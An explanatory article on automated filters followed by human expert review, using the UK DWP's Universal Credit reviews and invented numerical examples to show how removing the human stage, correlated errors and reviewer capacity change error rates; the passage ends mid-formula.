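# Automated filters followed by expert review, and what happens to errors when the human stage is removed

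## What is a two-stage decision pipeline?

In a two-stage decision pipeline, software examines every case and flags a few, a trained person reviews those few, and the organisation acts only on the ones the reviewer confirms. Benefit agencies use such pipelines to find wrong payments, hospitals to find disease, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. Software can process millions of cases at little cost per case, but it works only from the data it has and cannot ask anyone for more. Reviewers can ask, but they are slow and expensive, so the human stage is the obvious place to cut when an organisation wants to save money or time. Whether errors then increase depends on what the reviewers were doing.

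### One claim, from selection to decision

In 2026 the UK Department for Work and Pensions began testing a machine-learning model (a program that learns from past cases which new ones deserve attention) on claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps choose claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether someone already receiving the benefit gets the right amount. A spokesperson promised that staff would always decide the selected cases. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly why a claim is selected.

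The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the steps that follow selection, as they stood when simple rules or a random draw, not yet a model, chose the claims. An agent reads the claim, checks whether the claimant has complex needs, and sends a message asking for evidence. The claimant has two weeks to supply it, and payment may be suspended if they miss the deadline. The agent then reads the documents, prepares questions and interviews the claimant by telephone. If everything is in order, the agent closes the review. If the amount is too high or too low, the agent arranges a correction, and if the agent suspects fraud, the claim goes to a separate counter-fraud team. Some agents work for a contractor, TP, and cannot decide entitlement, so they return claims that need such a decision to the department's own staff.

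In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion of the referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the software selects claims for review, and a claim then reaches the fraud team when a human agent sends it there. The department does not regard the review itself as a fraud investigation, according to its *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments*.

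Reviews found an error in 21% of cases. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found what the department terms "incorrectness". IBTimes UK reported the same percentage, which it attributed to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. The yearly share fell as the programme grew, from 32% in 2022–23 to 24% and then 20%. The count includes underpayments, so some of these claimants gained from the review. The figures predate the trial, so they measure how the old selection rules performed, not the new model.

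In about 906,000 reviews, then, a person checked the claim and found nothing to correct. The pipeline worked for those claimants, but going through it was still hard on them. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab, quoted in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, points to weeks of stress, time pressure and the threat of lost income for people who only prove that they had the right amount all along. Some have to find documents that are years old. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) presents the first empirical study of the reviews. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants, which is enough to learn what a review can be like but not how often reviews go badly.

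### The vocabulary, with small numbers

The first stage is an automated filter, which scores or matches every case and picks some out. Each case it picks out is called a flag, and the flags together form the shortlist. In the second stage, expert review, a trained person examines each flag on the shortlist and can reject it.

Many filters give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that somebody has chosen. The Department for Work and Pensions runs a filter of this kind on Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can request before their first regular payment. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment. A request that scores above the threshold goes to a caseworker, and the money is held until the caseworker responds. Requests that raise no concern can be approved automatically.

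Four more terms describe how well a stage does its job. A hypothetical agency has 1,000 claims, 100 of which contain an error. Its filter scores each claim from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold of 70. The resulting shortlist has 285 claims, 60 with an error and 225 without.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that truly are what the filter looks for | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
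| Sensitivity | Share of the true cases that a stage picks out or confirms | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of the innocent or healthy cases that a stage wrongly picks out or confirms | 225 of 900, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged or acted-on cases that are right | 60 of 285, or 21% |

The last two rows are easy to mix up because the percentages have different denominators. The false positive rate is the percentage of people with claims in order who were flagged, while precision is the percentage of people on the shortlist who were flagged correctly. Here, 79% of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 25%.

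Precision also means little without prevalence for comparison. An agency that picked claims at random would reach a precision equal to the prevalence, here 10%, so the invented filter does twice as well as chance. The real reviews found errors in 20% of claims in 2024–25, while the department's random sampling of claims for its annual statistics found errors in 24%, so at face value the selection rules did worse than chance. The department told the National Audit Office that the figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more and the reviews target larger sums. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how much the rules add. The evidence for the advances model is better. The department mixes a randomised control group into the caseworkers' queue and removes the risk scores, so the same people judge both kinds of request in the same way. By that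 comparison, the model is around three times as good as chance at finding fraud risk.

All such figures are calculated as if the reviewer's verdict were always correct. If reviewers miss errors, or flag errors that aren't there, the reported precision is off by that much.

### What a flag is for

Which mistake does the most harm depends on what happens to a case after the filter has dealt with it.

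Fraud teams and content moderators flag people in order to take away a payment, a post or an account. The dangerous error here is the false positive, because it penalises someone who has done nothing wrong. Misses also do damage, since the fraudster keeps the money or the abusive post stays up, but the organisation or its users share that damage, whereas one person bears all of a mistaken penalty. Mistaken flags also affect some groups more than others. The department's own analysis for 2024–25 found that the advances model referred too many requests from claimants aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed. Caseworkers approve the legitimate requests, typically after a day's delay, but the claimants must first find extra evidence. The department had enough data to test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law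 protects.

Filters can also flag people who may need help, as in disease screening. A miss is the dangerous error there. In breast screening, an unneeded recall means a further test and an anxious wait for a healthy woman, while a missed tumour keeps growing. Benefit agencies also use filters this way. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. If the model flags a family by mistake, a caseworker spends some time on parents who were managing without help.

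The same software can also clear cases so that nobody looks at them, a third use that attracts less notice. The advances model does this when a low score sends a request to automatic approval. The more worrying error is again a miss, which is harder to discover here because no person opens the file. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied how to divide photographs of the retina between an algorithm and doctors looking for diabetic eye disease. The doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images, and the algorithm erred on about 4% when it handled all of them alone. The error rate was lowest, at about 3.5%, when the algorithm handled only some of the images and the doctors spread the effort saved over the rest. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the images. It settled positive diagnoses as well as negative ones, so it did more than clear cases,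 but the finding also applies to clearing. A low average error rate doesn't justify skipping human review unless someone knows which cases the software gets right.

Raghu and colleagues could check because they had expert diagnoses for every image. An agency in daily operation has no such answers for the cases it clears, and it can get them only by having people examine a random sample. The department uses a control group to do this for advances. The department also selects some Targeted Case Reviews at random, to check that no new type of error is spreading among claims the rules would not flag.

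### Why designers set the filter broad

Suppose the invented agency raises its threshold from 70 to 90. The shortlist shrinks from 285 claims to 100, and 35 of those contain an error, so precision rises from 21% to 35%. But the filter now misses 65 of the 100 faulty claims, up from 40.

When a competent reviewer will check the flagged claims, designers usually set a low threshold for flagging. The reviewer can dismiss a mistaken flag but never sees a claim the filter missed, so designers accept many mistaken flags in exchange for fewer misses. Scoring another claim costs almost nothing once the software exists, but the cost of expert review limits how low the threshold can go. From September 2024 to March 2025, the contractor TP reviewed nearly 155,000 Universal Credit claims for around £42 million, or roughly £270 each. Across all agents, the average in 2024–25 was about one claim per agent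 per day.

A careful organisation treats a flag from a broad filter as a reason to make further enquiries. In the autumn of 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions began asking banks to flag accounts where a claimant may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that such a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". That is true only as long as somebody makes the further enquiries. A filter with a precision of 21%, meaning that 79% of its flags are wrong, is a sensible way to choose cases for a reviewer, but the same software would be a terrible way to decide whose payments to stop.

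### Four states of the human stage

Expert review is intact when the reviewer sees the evidence, has time to weigh it and has the authority to reject the flag before anything happens to the person concerned. For advances, the department also does not tell caseworkers whether a request came from the model or another check, so they have to judge the file rather than rely on the score.

An organisation can also remove the human review stage, so that a flag triggers the action by itself. Everyone on the shortlist then loses out. In the invented agency, that means 285 claimants, 225 of them wrongly, even though the filter's accuracy has not changed.

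Often human review still happens, but only after the system has acted. The system stops a payment or removes a post, and a person looks at the case if whoever is affected appeals. This happened to parents in the UK when the tax authority stopped their child benefit based on travel records. The person affected now has to prove the mistake, so it gets corrected only if they notice it, understand the procedure and can find the papers in time.

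The line between an intact review stage and one that comes too late is less clear than official descriptions suggest, because suspending a claim pending review is itself an action. The department used to put flagged Universal Credit claims on hold while officials investigated. According to the 2024 news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a senior official told MPs that the department stopped doing this routinely after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that a suspension by the review team can last for months and does the same damage whether a human or a machine starts it. Targeted Case Reviews still carry this risk, because a claimant who misses the two-week deadline can lose income before any agent has found an error.

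Review is nominal when a person signs off each flag but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Nominal and real review look the same on an organisation chart, so one has to look at what reviewers do, starting with the share of flags they reject. If it is close to zero, either the filter is very accurate or the reviewers are approving its choices without proper checks. Agents in Targeted Case Reviews close about four cases in five without finding an error, so they do not appear to be simply approving the filter's choices. Hurried agents who overlooked errors would also produce a high figure, but these agents conduct an interview and spend most of a working day on each claim.

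## How do two stages change the number of errors?

A two-stage pipeline harms an innocent person only if both stages are wrong about the same case, but it misses a true case if either stage makes a mistake. Adding expert review therefore reduces wrong actions and increases missed cases, and removing it does the reverse. Simple arithmetic gives the size of both effects, which depends heavily on whether the two stages make their mistakes independently.

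### Multiplying the two stages

Doctors often give tests in series, so that only patients who test positive on a first test go on to a second. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the accuracy of such a series from the accuracy of its parts. Write $Se$ for sensitivity and $F$ for the false positive rate, with subscript 1 for the filter and 2 for the reviewer. The whole pipeline then has

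$$Se = Se_1 \times Se_2, \qquad F = F_1 \times F_2$$

Multiplying is valid if errors are independent given the true state of the case. The reviewer must be no more likely to wrongly flag an innocent case that the filter flagged than any other innocent case, and no more likely to recognize a true case that the filter found than one it missed. Böttcher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers commonly assume this independence because it keeps the mathematics simple and because manufacturers typically don't report how far their tests depend on each other.

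Reviewers cannot recover a case that the filter missed, so the pipeline's sensitivity cannot exceed the filter's. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that a sequence of two tests performs poorly if the first is insensitive, even when the second is excellent.

Precision follows from Bayes' rule. If the prevalence is $\pi$, the pipeline acts on a share $\pi Se_1 Se_2$ of all cases rightly and on a share $(1-\pi)F_1F_2$ wrongly, so

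$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,Se_1Se_2}{\pi\,Se_1Se_2 + (1-\pi)\,F_1F_2}$$

Odds are easier to calculate by hand than probabilities. The odds that a case is true start at $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and each stage that flags the case multiplies them by that stage's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate.

### An invented example with a million cases

A hypothetical agency has 1,000,000 cases, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are true. Its filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, so it flags 4,500 true cases and 19,900 of the 995,000 innocent ones, a precision of 18%. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The agency therefore acts on 4,050 true cases and 995 innocent ones, a precision of 80%.

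Each stage improves the odds that a case is true. Before any screening, those odds are 1 to 199. The filter multiplies them by 45 (90% divided by 2%), which still leaves more than four false flags for each true one. The reviewers multiply them by a further 18, bringing them to about 4 to 1 in favour.

If the agency drops the review and acts on all 24,400 flags, wrong actions rise from 995 to 19,900. Missed cases fall from 950 to 500, because reviewers no longer reject true flags by mistake. Reviewers wrongly confirm one false flag in twenty, so removing them multiplies wrong actions by twenty, regardless of the prevalence or the filter's accuracy.

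The reviewers examine only 2.4% of all cases, so an organisation can afford a slow and expensive second stage. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends the same order, with a highly sensitive test for everyone followed by a more specific and perhaps more expensive one for those who test positive. When a disease is rare, a single positive result is very weak evidence, but *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeated testing still eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, again provided that the tests err independently.

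### When both stages rely on the same faulty record

Suppose that half of the filter's false flags come from a faulty record, such as a wrong earnings figure from an employer, and that the reviewers check the same record and believe it. They confirm all 9,950 of those flags and 5% of the other 9,950. Although the filter is no less accurate and the reviewers are just as careful, about 10,450 wrong actions now pass review, over ten times as many as before, and precision drops from 80% to 28%.

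Testing the reviewers on a random sample of innocent cases would hardly reveal the problem. If the faulty records all belong to flagged cases, they affect only 1% of innocent people, so the reviewers would get about 6% of the sample wrong instead of 5%. On the shortlist, the same reviewers wrongly confirm more than half of the false flags. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that when two tests depend on each other, the accuracy of the second varies with the result of the first. An agency that wants to know how well its review works therefore has to test it on flagged cases.

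The formula needs only one more term. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives it for tests in series. In the notation used here,

$$F = F_1F_2 + \text{Cov}$$

where the covariance, Cov, is the share of innocent cases that both stages get wrong beyond what chance would produce. In the example, the product contributes 0.12% and the covariance 0.93%, so nearly all the wrong actions come from shared errors. Expressed as a correlation (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), this is about 0.28, which doesn't look alarming.

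Errors in real tests can be far from independent. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients with symptoms who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 who did not have cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of these patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A rule requiring two positive results would therefore have flagged nearly six times as many patients without cancer as independence predicts. The correlation between the two results in these patients was 0.48. Repeating the same test is close to the worst case, whereas a reviewer who telephones a claimant has evidence that the filter never had.

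Dependence does harm when both stages tend to wrongly flag the same innocent cases. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes this effect for tests in series. Among true cases, agreement between the stages helps, because the reviewer tends to recognise whatever the filter has found. When Böttcher and colleagues compared rapid antibody tests on samples from people with confirmed COVID-19, two tests were both positive about 40% more often than independence would predict. A pipeline with that pattern loses fewer true cases than the formula suggests.

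An organisation that knows how accurate each stage is on its own, but not how their errors overlap, can only set limits on the combined results, using the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. For the invented agency, the number of true cases found has a fairly narrow range, from 4,000 to 4,500. The number of wrong actions could be anywhere from zero to 19,900, so review might remove every false flag or none of them.

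Reviewers can also create the dependence themselves. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a modelling specification for organisations that mix people and AI agents, includes a reviewer who sees the earlier judgement and repeats it with some fixed probability. If the invented agency's reviewers did this with one flag in five and judged the rest as before, they would confirm 24% of the false flags. Wrong actions would rise from 995 to almost 4,800, and the agency would find only 90 more true cases.

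### A stricter filter instead of reviewers

An agency that removes the reviewers can also raise the filter's threshold until the filter alone causes only 995 wrong actions. This requires a false positive rate of 0.1%. If sensitivity at that threshold is 50%, an invented but plausible figure, the filter finds 2,500 true cases and misses 2,500, compared with 950 missed by the broad filter with review.

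So the agency can remove its reviewers without wronging more people, but it will miss more true cases. How many more depends on how well the filter separates true from innocent cases near the top of its scale. If the filter kept a sensitivity of 81% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would match the full pipeline exactly and the reviewers would add nothing. A claim that a filter is good enough to work alone should therefore include its sensitivity at the strict threshold, because the broad threshold is meant for selecting cases for review.

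### What a review is worth

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. Krivosheev, Casati and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Crowd and Machines for Multi-predicate Item Screening*, write the total loss as a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. They note that when software only decides which cases people will look at, wrongly screening a case out is often worse than wrongly flagging it. That reasoning no longer holds without the reviewers, because a false flag then leads to a penalty instead of taking a few minutes of somebody's time.

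Suppose that a review costs £20 and a missed case costs £2,000. Reviewing 24,400 flags costs £488,000, and the reviewers also reject 450 true flags, which costs another £900,000. The agency therefore spends or loses £1,388,000 to avoid 18,905 wrong actions, or about £73 for each, so review saves money overall if a wrong action costs more than £73.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions | Missed cases | Precision | Cost of reviews and missed cases |
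|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter alone | 19,900 | 500 | 18% | £1.0 million |
| Broad filter with review | 995 | 950 | 80% | £2.4 million |
| Same, but half the false flags rest on records that reviewers trust | about 10,450 | 950 | 28% | £2.4 million |
| Strict filter alone | 995 | 2,500 | 72% | £5.0 million |

Almost two-thirds of the cost of review comes from the true cases that reviewers wrongly reject, and the rest from their time. If they confirmed 95% of the true flags instead of 90%, the break-even point would fall to about £50. At 90%, the faulty records double it to about £147, because the same spending prevents half as many mistakes. If each review cost about £270, as the contractor TP's Universal Credit reviews did, the break-even point would be close to £400.

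The strict filter takes as many wrong actions as the pipeline with review and costs £2.6 million more, so it is the worse choice at these prices. It would be the better choice only if a missed case cost less than about £315. That figure may be realistic for an online platform looking for minor spam, but it is hardly realistic for a hospital looking for tumours.

The result also depends on who estimates the costs. An agency that counts only its own spending on correspondence and a correction could easily put the cost of a wrongly stopped payment below £73. The claimant who went without the money would put it much higher. The two could agree on every error rate in the example and still disagree about whether to keep the reviewers.

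### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the paper examines how the arrangement of decision-makers affects the total number of these errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

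Suppose each of two independent evaluators approves 80% of good projects and 25% of bad ones. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts 64% of the good projects and 6% of the bad, while a polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts 96% of the good and 44% of the bad. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) describes each person's chance of approving a project as a curve that rises smoothly with the project's quality. Requiring unanimity shifts the organisation's curve towards higher quality, so a project must be better to have the same chance of approval.

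A filter followed by review is a hierarchy for the decision to act against someone. The invented agency could instead run a polyarchy, acting whenever either the filter or a reviewer flagged a case. It would then miss only 50 true cases, but it would wrongly act against nearly 69,000 people and need reviewers for the 975,600 cases the filter did not flag. The same pipeline is a polyarchy when the decision is whether to pay someone. For example, either the model or a caseworker can release a Universal Credit advance, so it is refused only if both decide against it.

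Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost. The cost is crucial because enough fallible people in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, provided that they did better than chance, as the earlier *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) explains. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies this theory to joint decisions by people and machines, where the designer can also choose which kind of error the machine should favour, for instance by setting its threshold according to the cost of each error.

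*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to the model. The more strongly the evaluators' errors about bad projects are correlated, the more bad projects pass a unanimity rule, and evaluators who agree almost perfectly do no better than one of them alone. Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Among openly available models from different families, the underlying judgements had an average correlation of around 0.6. When the same model was asked several times, the typical correlation was close to 1, and taking a majority vote of three answers helped very little.

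If an organisation replaced its reviewers with a second AI model, its pipeline would still have two stages but would probably let through many more errors than the multiplication predicts. The study measured only language models, so it does not show how much human reviewers' errors overlap with a filter's.

### When one stage beats two

Adding a stage can even make the selection worse. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove this in *Dynamic screening* for organisations that must accept a fixed share of cases. In their example, a government has preventive treatment for 5% of the population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk. Risk runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally common, and a simple test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The government can treat the 5% with the highest readings, or it can give the top 10% a better test, with an error of at most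 0.2, and treat the half who score highest on that test.

The single test does slightly better. On these assumptions, the average risk of those treated is about 0.925 with one test and 0.922 with two, while a perfect test would reach 0.975. To leave the second test enough people to choose from, the government has to lower the threshold on the first, which admits people whom a one-stage rule would have turned away. Most of the people the second test compares already have a high risk, and the differences between them are small relative to the test's error, so it selects some of the wrong people.

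Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the result is general. If the accepted share is small enough, one stage selects better cases than two stages with the same error and threshold. This still holds if the thresholds differ, and even if the second test is far more accurate, as long as each stage does a substantial part of the screening. When the organisation accepts most cases and rejects only the worst, two stages select better cases than one. In the treatment example, that happens when there is enough treatment for more than about 70% of people. With very many lenient stages, the selection approaches that of an error-free test, so adding one referee can make the selection worse even when adding ten would improve it.

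The theorems are less of a warning for fraud or moderation than they seem. They assume a quota, and the invented agency has none. Its reviewers cut the number of actions from 24,400 to 5,045, and most of the benefit comes from the people they spare. The theorems also assume that cases are graded on a continuous scale instead of being sorted into true and false, and that the second stage ignores the first score once a case has passed. An organisation that combined the two readings could avoid the loss. The theorems apply most directly where places are scarce and each stage decides afresh, as in hiring or the allocation of a rare treatment. They would also apply to a fraud team with a fixed number of penalties to issue.

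### Three meanings of "error rate"

Official statements about such systems often give an "error rate" without naming the denominator. The invented agency could truthfully report an error rate of 2%, its filter's false positive rate, or 82%, the share of its actions that would be wrong if it acted on every flag.

Unlike the false positive rate, the share of wrong actions depends on prevalence. If 10% of the cases were true instead of 0.5%, the same filter would still flag 2% of innocent people, but only 17% of its actions would be wrong. Comparing one agency's false positive rate with another's share of wrong actions therefore requires knowing the prevalence and the sensitivity too. For instance, the 93% often quoted for Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud decisions is the share of fraud findings that proved wrong, not the share of innocent claimants who were flagged.

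A third measure, the success rate of appeals, depends on who appeals. In the invented agency with its review in place, 995 of 5,045 actions, or 20%, are wrong. Suppose that one in ten of the wrongly penalised people appeal and 80% of them win, while one in fifty of the rightly penalised appeal and 10% of them win. About 88 of 180 appeals then succeed. The agency's critics can report that 49% of appeals succeed, and the agency can reply that appeals overturn only 1.7% of its actions, but neither figure is close to the actual error rate of 20%.

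Calculating either of the other rates from appeal results requires knowing how often each group appeals and wins. Those frequencies can change when an organisation cuts its reviewers. If the appeals procedure becomes harder to find or the deadline shorter, fewer people appeal, and the number of overturned decisions can fall while the number of wrong ones rises. A sound comparison of the periods before and after a cut needs the same measure in both, preferably from an independently checked random sample of decisions.

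## How are the filter and the hand-over to reviewers designed?

Designers of a two-stage pipeline must decide what the filter looks for, the confidence threshold for flagging a case, how many flags the reviewers can handle, who reviews which cases, and what information reviewers see. These choices depend on one another. In particular, a filter backed by reviewers usually needs a different threshold from the same filter used alone.

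### What counts as a true case

A filter learns from labelled examples, so its designers must first decide what the label means. Raghu and colleagues studied retina photographs graded on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease. They counted an image as positive if it was grade 3 or higher, meaning that the patient needs immediate attention from a specialist. Under that definition, a patient with mild disease is a negative case, and flagging her counts as an error.

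The labels also depend on who assigns them. The training images typically carried one to three grades from doctors working separately. For the much smaller set of test images, several doctors discussed the diagnosis and agreed on a grade. Agreed grades take more of the doctors' time, so it makes sense to reserve them for the test, where bad labels would distort every accuracy figure. An agency that both trains and tests its filter on reviewers' past decisions can't tell which of the reviewers' mistakes the filter has learned to repeat.

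### Chow's rule and the two thresholds

The theory of when a machine should pass a case to someone else began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (where the machine declines to name the character), and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

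In its simplest form, the rule treats all errors as equally bad and counts a rejection as a fraction $c$ of an error. The machine should decide only if its chance of being wrong is below $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If $p$ is the probability that a case is true, the machine labels the case true when $p > 1-c$, labels it false when $p < c$, and refers everything in between. With $c = 0.2$, the machine decides alone when $p$ is above 80% or below 20%.

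In most pipelines the two errors have different costs. Suppose that a review costs £20, a wrong action £500 and a missed case £2,000, and that reviewers are always right. Acting on a case without review then costs £500 × (1 − p) on average, and clearing it costs £2,000 × p. Review is the cheapest option when both of these exceed £20, which is when

$$\frac{20}{2000} < p < 1 - \frac{20}{500}$$

or between 1% and 96%. Reviewers should therefore see any flag with more than a 4% chance of being wrong and any unflagged case with more than a 1% chance of being true. The filter clears cases below the lower threshold automatically and acts automatically on cases above the upper one.

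| Chance that the case is true | Cost of clearing it | Cost of review | Cost of acting on it | Cheapest | Cheapest without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £10 | £20 | £497.50 | Clear | Clear |
| 5% | £100 | £20 | £475 | Review | Clear |
| 20% | £400 | £20 | £400 | Review | Either |
| 60% | £1,200 | £20 | £200 | Review | Act |
| 98% | £1,960 | £20 | £10 | Act | Act |

The band between the thresholds is wide here because review is cheap. If a review cost about £270, roughly what the contractor TP's Universal Credit reviews cost, the band would run only from 13.5% to 46%, and at £400 it would disappear. The upper threshold also depends heavily on the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action cost £5,000 instead of £500, the filter would need 99.6% confidence to act without review.

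Content moderation systems often act automatically on the highest-scoring content. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes platforms such as Facebook, where software handles easily detected violations and moderators screen the rest. The Department for Work and Pensions' model for Universal Credit advances has only the lower threshold. In terms of Chow's rule, the department treats a wrong refusal as so serious that no score justifies one without review.

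### When the score is not a probability

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. If lowering the tolerated risk of error from 5% to 4% sends another 1,000 cases to reviewers, the filter would have made between 40 and 50 errors on those cases. An organisation could add up such figures to estimate its errors without knowing any true answers, provided that the filter's probabilities were correct.

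A filter's scores often aren't accurate probabilities. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks, which they used, are known for scores that do not match real frequencies. A case with a score of 0.96 may have a 15% chance of error. This doesn't matter to an organisation that only wants to rank cases, but Chow's rule needs actual probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. The rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold a case lies on, so a designer only needs to check how often cases with scores near the two thresholds turn out to be true.

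In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguous cases, where similar examples had different outcomes, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous case tends to get a middling score, so two thresholds will usually send it to a reviewer. Novel cases are harder to deal with. A reading from a broken sensor, or a file built to deceive the software, can get an unwarranted score near 0 or 1, and the pipeline then settles it automatically. One remedy is a separate check that compares each case with the training data before the filter scores it and sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a check can't detect ambiguity, because it doesn't use the filter's output. A pipeline that makes automatic decisions at both ends of the score range therefore needs both the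 thresholds and the check.

### How many cases the reviewers can handle

The 1% and 96% thresholds depend on the agency being able to buy as many reviews as it wants. Usually the number of reviewers is fixed, at least for the year, and the designer has to fit the threshold to it. Raghu and colleagues set their algorithm's threshold so that it referred the same number of patients as the doctors had. This keeps the specialists' workload unchanged, but it bases the threshold on the size of the clinic rather than the costs of the two errors.

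*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy gives each task to whichever person or model has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for using up capacity. The penalties are just high enough to keep everyone within their limits. In the example with £20 reviews, the agency would raise the notional price of a review until reviewers could handle the remaining cases. If that happened at £100, the band would shrink to between 5% and 80%.

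The band shrinks from both ends, so the last cases to lose their review are those with about a 20% chance of being true. Review reduces the expected loss most there, because clearing the case and acting on it carry the same expected loss. When the software may act alone, the highest-scoring cases need a reviewer least, which contradicts the common habit of giving reviewers those cases first. That habit is right for an organisation that never acts without review, because it takes no action on unreviewed cases, and missing the cases most likely to be true carries the greatest expected loss.

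Capacity also varies from day to day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system in which a language model answers questions and can refer doubtful ones to a queue of experts. If $h$ is the chance that the answer is right and $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer, the system should refer the question when

$$c_e(1-h) > M_t(b)$$

where $M_t(b)$ is the full cost of one more referral at time $t$ with $b$ questions already waiting. That cost includes the delay that the referral causes to later ones. Delay builds up quickly. In the simplest version, where experts finish at most one question per round, the waiting cost of clearing a backlog is proportional to $b(b+1)$, so a backlog of 20 costs nearly four times as much as a backlog of 10.

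A fixed threshold therefore refers too many cases on busy days and too few on quiet ones. Saketos and colleagues used 50,000 medical exam questions to compare a method that takes the queue into account with one that ignores it. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts dealt with every referral before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they fell behind. The queue in their model also has a maximum length, and when it is full, the language model's answer stands, however doubtful. A real pipeline with the same rule would send no new cases to expert review at its busiest times.

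The same study addresses a problem that affects every filter with automatic decisions. Its system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it, so it cannot learn from the answers it accepts. A few lucky results early on could make a certain level of confidence look safe. The system would then stop referring answers at that level and would get no feedback to correct the mistake. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. This estimate starts at zero, so the system leans towards referral until enough reviews have come back.

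### Who reviews what

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, as if all reviewers were equally good at all cases. Raghu and colleagues dropped this assumption. They trained one small network to predict from a retina image whether doctors would disagree about it, as a sign of human error, and another to predict whether the diagnostic algorithm would be wrong. They then subtracted the second prediction from the first to get a triage score for each image. The algorithm handled the images with high scores, and doctors spent their time on the rest.

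Doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the images. The advantage of triage over full automation therefore came partly from finding those images and partly from the extra attention that doctors could give to the rest. Ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, without predicting human error, also beat full automation, but by less. This ranking identified 35% of the images as a group on which the algorithm made no errors, compared with 44% for the two-network method. The test set was small, so the true error rate in either group could be slightly above zero.

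Learning to defer goes a step further and trains the filter with the reviewer's decisions in view. Mozannar and Sontag write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

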